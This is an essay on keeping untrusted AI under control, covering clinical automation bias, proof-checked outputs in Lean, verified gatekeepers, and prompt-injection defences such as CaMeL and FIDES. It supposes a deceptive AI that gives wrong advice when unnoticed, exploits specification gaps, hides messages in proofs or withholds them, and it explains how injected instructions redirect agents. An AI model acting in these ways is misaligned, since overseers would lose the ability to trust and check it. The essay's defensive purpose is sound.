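Advice can fail because a doctor ignores it when it is right or accepts it when it is wrong. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's suggestions. The FDA guidance uses the term to cover both following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

In the 2026 Penda trial, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 439 of these, the clinician wrongly disregarded some or all of the good advice, even if the 716 included all 82 alerts with neutral or poor advice and all 195 cases of full compliance.

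The earlier Penda study found the same problem. In its first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. In one visit during this period, the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of an infant's breathing. The infant died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which were not yet reliably visible.

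The clearest evidence that doctors can rely too much on AI advice comes from an experiment in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

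The average also includes three cases with good advice, so if the wrong advice affected only the three cases it concerned, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Training did not prevent the problem, and the trial cannot show whether training reduced it, because every participant was trained.

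The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice led to lower accuracy than no advice. These experiments may underestimate the danger from a deliberately deceptive AI, which could give wrong advice only when the doctor was least likely to notice.

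Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are hard to fix together. If a hospital warns its doctors to distrust the AI, they will probably reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Fixing both depends on whether doctors can tell right advice from wrong.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 75 of 100 cases correctly, and an AI diagnoses 90 correctly. The cases divide as follows:

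- Both are right in 70.
- Only the AI is right in 20.
- Only the doctor is right in 5.
- Both are wrong in 5.

When the two disagree, suppose the doctor follows right advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. To keep the example simple, assume that the doctor never changes a diagnosis the AI agrees with and that the cases where both are wrong stay wrong. The pair then gets this many right:

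70 + (20 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.6) = 83

The AI's advice raised the number of cases the doctor got right from 75 to 83. The AI alone would have got 90 right. The doctor corrected three of its mistakes but rejected ten of its right answers.

If r is the share of right advice that the doctor follows in these disagreements, and w the share of wrong advice, the pair beats the AI alone when:

5 × (1 − w) > 20 × (1 − r)

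The left side is the number of AI mistakes that the doctor corrects, and the right side is the number of right answers that the doctor rejects. If the doctor still follows 40% of the wrong advice (w), they have to follow more than 85% of the right advice (r). Even a doctor who followed none of the wrong advice would have to follow more than 75% of the right advice.

| Situation | Doctor alone | AI alone | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Pair |
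|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI, doctor often rejects its advice | 75 | 90 | 50% | 40% | 83 |
| Better AI, doctor accepts nearly all right advice | 75 | 90 | 95% | 40% | 92 |
| Better AI, doctor accepts everything | 75 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| AI only as good as the doctor | 75 | 75 | 50% | 40% | 77 |

In the last row, both are right in 55 cases, only the doctor is right in 20, only the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 5. The doctor's habits are the same as in the first row, but the pair is right more often than the AI alone because the AI makes many more mistakes that the doctor can correct.

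Correlated errors also limit how well a doctor and an AI can do together. If the doctor were right only when the AI was also right, the doctor could do no better than to accept all of the AI's advice.

As the AI improves, the doctor has less to add. Suppose the AI gets 98 of 100 cases right, including 24 the doctor would get wrong, and the doctor could correct only one of the AI's two mistakes. Rejecting one right answer would cancel out that correction. Hospitals would then have a reason to remove the doctor's check to save money or time.

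However, the example counts every mistake equally. Missing a case of meningitis is much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, so a doctor who catches the AI's most dangerous mistakes could be worth keeping even if the pair gets fewer diagnoses right than the AI alone.

### AI-supported breast screening

AI has produced better results in breast screening than in most written-case trials, with a much narrower output. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, which carries about 3.3 bits. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in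 breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could also use the software as decision support.

The trial's first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection was just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis in which the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which is about what we would expect if two radiologists read only 12% of the examinations and one radiologist read the rest.

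Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Better screening should also leave fewer cancers to appear between screening rounds. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure.

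The software does slightly more than advise. A radiologist still makes every diagnosis, but if the score is 9 or less, one radiologist reads the images instead of two, and nobody approves the change. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of those that appeared between screening rounds. Under the Swedish procedure, only one radiologist would have read the images for more than half of the cancers that appeared between rounds, although some of these may have been impossible to see at the time.

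In the US, this software could not use the exemption for decision support, however carefully radiologists checked its advice, because it analyses medical images.

### Changes to the interface that helped

At Penda, the timing of AI advice strongly affected whether clinicians acted on it. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. So Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished each field. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models with stronger reasoning, because late advice was less likely to change a decision.

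Interrupting clinicians only for likely and serious errors helped too. In early tests, the tool issued too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold and kept red alerts for serious gaps such as missing vital signs. Penda also added a green tick, because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was still coming.

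Penda then began tracking how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. It coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of such visits fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the introductory period to 12.7% afterwards. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, and clinicians had more practice with it.

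If a system alerts only on likely errors, clinicians may take its silence for approval. The model's colours were informative, but green did not mean that the treatment was right. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's last colour for treatment was green, and in 68% of those where it was red.

Showing the model's reasoning can help clinicians judge its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, compared three formats. A standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points over no advice, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but both differences could have been due to chance. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that accuracy with the third format, step-by-step reasoning, was 7.2 points higher than with the standard answer and 9.7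 points higher than with the list, or about 12 points higher than with no advice. This supports the FDA's emphasis on letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

Another approach is to ask doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as the player does in the proposed chess experiment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy improved. The exercise did not compare them with students who saw the AI's answer first, so it does not show whether committing first helped. Some of the improvement may have come from the students thinking about the case for longer.

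ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, used a stricter version. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the examination went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The design protects against both failures because the AI cannot influence the first readings and the radiologists cannot overlook its warning. But it keeps both human readings and can add a discussion, so it loses much of the time saving that MASAI achieved.

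### What the human check costs in time

In the 2025 Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would total about 23,000 hours. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error prevented. The tool also prevented some diagnostic errors in that time. Visits took longer mainly when the model had responded many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with its comments.

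The 2026 trial found a much smaller increase in consultation time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although consultations with the tool tended to be slightly longer. Penda added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice in that trial, which may be why they spent so little extra time on it. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 that clinicians with the tool saved on antibiotics. Even one extra minute of a clinician's time probably costs more than the model.

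The GPT-4 trials also gave different results for time. Physicians took about two minutes longer per case when they used GPT-4 to decide on treatment and other next steps. In the diagnosis trial, they took 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. MASAI saved a lot of time because a low score removed the need for a second reading, whereas Penda's tool added comments to a visit that the clinician still had to carry out in full.

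## Outputs accepted only with a proof

A clinician checking AI advice needs time and can still reject good advice or accept bad advice. A computer program can check a mathematical proof quickly and without getting tired, which allows a different kind of confinement. An untrusted AI may output anything, but the trusted wrapper discards whatever does not come with a complete proof. The arrangement has three steps:

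1. People write a specification, such as a theorem to prove or a rule that a piece of software must obey.
2. The AI searches for an answer and a proof that it meets the specification, by any method.
3. A conventional program checks every step of the proof and accepts the answer only if all of them are valid.

The AI's motives don't affect the third step. A chess player has to wonder whether an adviser is lying, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote it is hostile or friendly.

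### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early neural network that wrote Lean proofs. One task was to prove that for every whole number n from 9 upwards, this expression is a perfect square:

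((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!

Here n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof needs a number whose square equals the expression, and the network proposed n + 1. A standard routine could then confirm it with algebra:

(n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Finding n + 1 took some insight, but checking it took one line. This difference can be enormous in longer proofs. With 20 plausible moves at each of 30 steps, there are about 10³⁹ possible sequences, but the checker follows only the one it receives.

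Each step of a Lean proof calls a tactic, a small program that replaces the statement to be proved with simpler ones, until none are left. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, so they must output their reasoning in a basic logical language, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks against a fixed set of rules. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but Lean won't accept an invalid proof from it unless the kernel is faulty too. The kernel is small enough for experts to read, and programmers have written separate kernels that can recheck the same proof.

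### A wide interface with a strict check

Proofs can be very long. The Lean code for one recent result in physics runs to about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is about 320 million bits, compared with 2.3 bits for a collision-avoidance advisory. An interface that accepts proofs this long is not narrow, so its safety comes from checking them.

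The wrapper therefore has to do more than check that a file compiles without errors. Lean lets authors mark a missing step with "sorry" and gives only a warning. Authors can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and a single contradictory axiom lets an author prove anything. An AI could redefine a symbol so that a theorem looks right but is easier to prove than the intended one. A Lean file can also run code while it compiles, so a hostile file could attack the machine that checks it.

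To prevent this, the wrapper should keep its own copy of the theorem, allow only standard axioms, and check the proof in an isolated environment. The Lean project's leaderboard for hard formalisation problems verifies submissions automatically with a tool called comparator, which compares each one with the original statement.

Even a valid proof could carry a hidden message, or comments meant to manipulate the people who read it. An operator could delete the proof after checking it and pass on one bit, the fact that the theorem is true. But mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, and they couldn't learn that from one bit. Requiring a proof also doesn't ensure that the AI will try to find one. If no proof arrives, the statement may be false or too hard to prove, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it.

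In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) worried that a very capable Oracle could exploit flaws in specialised tools, such as the computer algebra systems that solve equations, to give answers that people would struggle to verify. They recommended linking computer algebra systems to theorem provers. At the time, writing a proof for a proof assistant was often harder than the most rigorous work on paper, but AI has since taken over much of that labour.

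### From school competitions to open problems

OpenAI's early network proved 41.2% of the statements in miniF2F, a collection of secondary-school competition problems. Each new proof became training data. This worked because Lean could reliably check proofs without a person marking them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025), used the same kind of feedback on a much larger scale. A language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is still useful for training.

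At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A second system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was at the silver-medal level. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would not have solved the original.

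Researchers then moved on to unsolved problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues point out that language models are too unreliable for much mathematical research and that formal proofs can reduce this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had found the solutions, using computation that would have cost customers about $2,000.

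noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that the ten papers fill 249 pages. A machine can check their logic without anyone reading them, but it can't check who deserves credit for the ideas. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Experts found this by reading the work closely.

A month later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Making the proof machine-checkable therefore added about a fifth to the time, which is little compared with the labour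 that Sarma and Hay described.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

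OpenAI's release included results that had not passed a machine check. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong. About half of the results came out without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

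A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that relied on a wrong sign, so requiring a formal proof prevents this kind of error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

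Independent checking by people went much more slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

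The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. One OpenAI manuscript claims the weaker result that none of these points has a real part above 7/8, and another gives the still weaker limit of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still reviewing it in late October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

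Another prominent manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium Prize Problem. In late November the proof still had not passed independent checks, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the result simplified his own work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

The blogger thezvi argues that the model's own checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. That argument is reasonable for the famous results but weak for a manuscript that hardly anyone has read. Some of the texts are also very hard to follow. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said he would have rejected one as unintelligible if he had received it as a journal editor.

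Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have kept the three withdrawn manuscripts out of the first release, but also delayed about 58% of the main results, many of them probably correct. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formalisations, so under a stricter rule some of these results would have been released later rather than never.

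### The specification gap

A proof assistant can confirm that the statement in the file is true, but not that it means what its author intended. The difference between the statement's actual meaning and its intended meaning is called the specification gap.

Division by zero is a simple example. On paper, 100/0 has no value, but in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, any number divided by zero is zero. Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, and this convention saves mathematicians from proving that the denominator is nonzero every time they write a fraction. It causes no contradiction, because rules such as (a / b) × b = a still require b to be nonzero.

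Suppose that an engineer wants to prove that a medical pump never delivers a drug faster than 5 mg an hour, and writes the requirement as:

dose / time ≤ 5

Suppose an engineer limits a drug pump to 5 mg per hour by writing the specification as dose / time ≤ 5. A pump that delivers 100 mg over 20 hours just meets it. A pump that delivers all 100 mg at once has a time of zero, and it also meets the specification because the proof assistant Lean calculates 100/0 as 0. The proof would be valid, but the pump could kill the patient. If the engineer instead wrote dose ≤ 5 × time, the second pump would fail, because 100 is greater than 0.

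If a specification contains a mistake, an honest AI might prove the faulty version without anyone noticing. An AI that chose its outputs for their effects could deliberately look for such mistakes, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. People therefore have to read the specification and the definitions it depends on, even if they never read the proof.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes announcement does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper, which is the one mathematicians were trying to follow.

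Experts disagree more seriously about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of this Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously. OpenAI claimed such a proof in October 2026 and asked five outside physicists to assess it. They checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied, but acknowledged that they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

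Proof checking is meant to save experts work by letting them concentrate on the statement and leave the argument to the kernel. But in his post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI proved the wrong statement. One can sometimes show that a series of approximations must have some limit without learning much about that limit. The official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes important properties of the limit, and Woit argues that OpenAI has not done so. The physicists maintain that the result meets the standard statements of the problem. Lean cannot settle this, because the dispute is about which theorem the problem requires.

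HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that the physicists also used Astra to help them understand the Lean code. This is understandable given the code's million lines, but it makes the check less independent. If Astra shares a blind spot with the model that wrote the proof, both could misread the same definition. The committee later released the full manuscript, including claims about more complicated theories. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit considers its assessments of those further claims highly incomplete.

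### Verified software

The same method works for programs. People write a specification of what the program must do, the AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the wrapper runs the program only if the proof is valid. Unlike tests, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 82% in Dafny, which automates many routine proof steps. The tasks differed between languages, so the gap is not entirely due to the tools. Models have become much better at Lean proofs in the year since, so these results probably underestimate what current models can do.

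Better provers do not close the specification gap. Suppose the specification for a login program is:

if the password is correct, grant access

If a specification requires only that the correct password grant access, a program that grants access to everybody satisfies it. The specification must also require that a wrong password not grant access. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues used 189 programming tasks to test whether models could write specifications themselves. The best general-purpose model they tested wrote a specification that was both correct and complete only about half of the time. People could ask an AI to draft specifications, but they would have to check the drafts carefully, especially if the same AI was going to write the program.

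A specification covers only what its language can describe. A verified login program might compare the password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. Its answers would all be correct, but the time it took would reveal how many of the opening characters an attacker had guessed correctly. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, and the proof would not rule it out unless the specification included timing.

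Many useful programs have no short specification. Engineers can specify that a compiler must preserve the meaning of the code it translates, but it is much harder to define what makes a website easy to use or a game enjoyable. For such programs, developers can still verify particular properties, for example that one user can never read another's files, and test the rest.

### Safeguarded AI and proofs about the physical world

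Some researchers want to use proofs to confine AI that acts in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the part of the world that matters.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, or how unlikely they must be.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

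The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme around this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for the proof, and train a version of the AI that is easier to verify. People would audit the world model, and a formally verified proof checker would check the proof.

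Dalrymple prefers proofs to testing a model on a finite set of questions, for the same reason that researchers verified the ACAS Xu networks. Most of the ACAS Xu proofs covered single outputs, whereas the gatekeeper's proofs cover what happens in the world afterwards.

Balancing an electricity grid is one proposed application. In a simplified example, a power station and a wind farm share a transmission line that can carry 500 MW. An AI chooses the station's output, p, to keep costs low. The wind farm's output, w, changes with the weather.

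- World model: the line carries p + w, and w is always between 0 and 120 MW.
- Specification: p + w must never exceed 500 MW.
- Proof: if p is at most 380, then p + w is at most 380 + 120 = 500.
- Gatekeeper: a program allows any choice of p up to 380 and blocks the rest.

The AI can use any reasoning to choose p, and nobody has to understand it. In a real grid, a change at one power station alters the flow on many lines, and the controller has to plan ahead. The proof would therefore be far harder to find, but the checking program would still only need to follow it.

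ARIA's programme set out to show that such a system could improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use of the system would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's other suggested fields include supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of mobile-phone signals. The plan was to demonstrate a verified controller in simulation and to get an organisation to use one in practice.

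The thesis is unusually frank about how much confinement might reduce performance. Dalrymple argues that competing countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees if the approach took less than 15 years to protect humanity against dangerous AI and captured more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. In his simplified model, people currently expect 3% and a wait of 30 years, so cooperation looks pointless. A successful programme could change those expectations enough to make cooperation rational, as long as each side believed that the others would cooperate too. The percentages are assumptions, but the programme's threshold would still allow a loss of up to 95% of the potential value.

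Dalrymple changed the plan after publishing the first version in February 2024. ARIA brought forward its search for applications, because researchers needed to know early what users would require. It also decided to fund the machine-learning work as a single large project. The most important technical change was to relax the guarantees. The first version called for sound bounds, which are limits on risk that are proven correct. The revised version also allows estimates that are certain to become accurate only as computation grows without limit, if developers also train the system against attempts to make it fail. This makes the approach practical for more complicated systems, but such an estimate can be wrong when an operator relies on it.

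### Can a physical model be accurate enough?

A proof about the transmission line applies to the world model, and the real line may behave differently. If new turbines raise the wind farm's maximum to 135 MW, the line could carry 515 MW even though every step of the proof is valid. The line might also need maintenance and be safe only up to 400 MW, like the one in Google DeepMind's example of an AI causing a power cut by mistake. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about AI's effects on the world would require far better models and data than we have. Mathematicians don't have this problem, because the properties they prove about numbers follow from the definitions.

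One reply is that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen. Engineers can achieve this with pessimistic assumptions. If they assume that the wind farm might produce anything up to 150 MW, the gatekeeper limits the station to 350 MW and the proof holds with the new turbines. This lowers the station's permitted output by 30 MW, or about 8%. Mobileye faced the same choice with its distance rule, when it had to decide how hard to assume the car in front can brake.

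Dalrymple also wants models that can express uncertainty instead of predicting a single outcome. Suppose records show that the wind farm exceeds 120 MW in at most one hour in 10,000. The proof can then show that the original rule risks an overload at most that often, or about once every 14 months of continuous operation. Operators can decide whether that is acceptable. They can also measure the wind farm's output and switch to a fallback controller when it nears the edge of the model's range, as in the Simplex architecture.

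These replies are convincing when engineers know which quantities matter and can put reasonable limits on them, as they often can for power lines. They don't cover something the model leaves out, such as a cable that a contractor has cut. Human auditors might notice the omission, but a proof might make them less inclined to look.

The difficulty is much greater for AI systems whose actions affect people's bodies or beliefs. In a clinical trial, a gatekeeper could prove that the schedule gives every patient the planned number of visits and that no dose exceeds the protocol's limit. It could not prove that an untested drug is harmless, because nobody has a model of the human body that includes every possible side effect. Assuming the worst would not help, because the only safe decision would then be to withhold the drug.

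## Language-model agents behind a security layer

Nobody can prove that an office assistant's next e-mail will do no damage, but engineers can enforce simpler rules, such as never sending a private file to an address that came from somebody else's e-mail. To enforce this rule, software only has to track where the address came from, without predicting what the recipient will do.

Language-model agents need such rules because they can't reliably separate instructions from information. An assistant that summarises e-mail receives the user's request and the text of the e-mails as one stream of words. If an e-mail contains instructions, the model may follow them, using whatever access the user has given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who named the attack, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection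 attacks* (2025) that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input and safely apply them to another part.

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or use a second model to detect them, but both methods sometimes fail. If a detector catches 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different e-mails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that defeated one combination of such defences every time and twelve others with similar ease. Some designers have therefore stopped relying on the model to resist planted instructions and use ordinary software to control what it may do.

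### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is conventional software that runs a program line by line. One model, the planner, decides what to do. The other, the reader, extracts facts from untrusted text and has no access to tools.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Somebody else may have edited those notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

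1. The planner receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. The interpreter starts the program, fetches the notes and marks them as untrusted.
3. The reader extracts the name and the address. The program specifies a type for each value, so the reader can't return a paragraph where the program expects an e-mail address.
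4. The interpreter stores both values and records that they came from the notes. The planner never sees them.
5. The interpreter fetches the document with that name.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. If the user's rules already trust the address, it sends the document. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve.

Instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished it before anything opened the notes, but they can still change the values the program uses. An attacker could make the reader return the attacker's address, which passes the type check because it has the right form. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, and the CaMeL researchers pointed out this flaw in his version. CaMeL's interpreter fixes this by tracking where the address came from.

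Even with a rule about recipients, the altered notes could name the wrong document, and Bob, whose address the user trusts, might receive a colleague's salary review. To prevent this, the interpreter also has to check whether Bob is allowed to read that file. CaMeL can attach such permissions to each value, but only if somebody has recorded them.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the rules. It also warns that people asked to approve too many actions may start approving everything, much as doctors can come to accept an AI's advice without checking it. The reader's job is easier than the planner's, so a smaller model may be able to do it. If that model runs on the user's own computer, the company that supplies the planner never sees the notes.

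### Information-flow rules in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before the system reads the files, whereas FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner choose its next step after each result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES does this while keeping fixed rules.

FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted file is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

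Conventional code then applies two main rules before it calls a tool:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it depends on trusted data alone.
- The agent may send data only to people who may read all of it.

If the planner read an untrusted e-mail, every decision it made afterwards would be untrusted, and the code would block consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text behind a label such as "e-mail 1". The planner can use the label to forward the e-mail without reading it, or have an isolated reader model answer a question about it. It can also open the e-mail, but then these restrictions apply.

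Restricting the reader's possible answers limits how much influence an attacker gets, to one bit if the answer must be yes or no. Free text sets no such limit. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could let the planner act on a one-bit answer even if it came from untrusted text.

For example, a user might ask the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The planner sees only the reader's yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the details into a second hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar. An attacker who wrote one of the e-mails can't use it to make the agent send out files, but can use it to put a false meeting in the calendar, because the e-mail influences both the answer and the details.

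The labels also miss some indirect leaks. If an agent sends a public message only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the message can infer that the file mentions one, even though the message doesn't quote it. Preventing this would in practice mean banning public actions once the agent has read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and accept the leak. Lampson similarly suggested that some customers might accept a limited covert channel.

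### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also has 36 attacks meant to redirect the agent through the data it reads.

CaMeL is usually reported to solve 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the protection. The first version solved 67%. A loss of seven percentage points is small for a system that can block a whole class of attacks by design. CaMeL also uses more computation because it runs two models, and Kolluri and colleagues list higher token use among the drawbacks of this kind of defence.

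Costa and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with the same ordinary agent under the information-flow rules. None of these runs included attacks:

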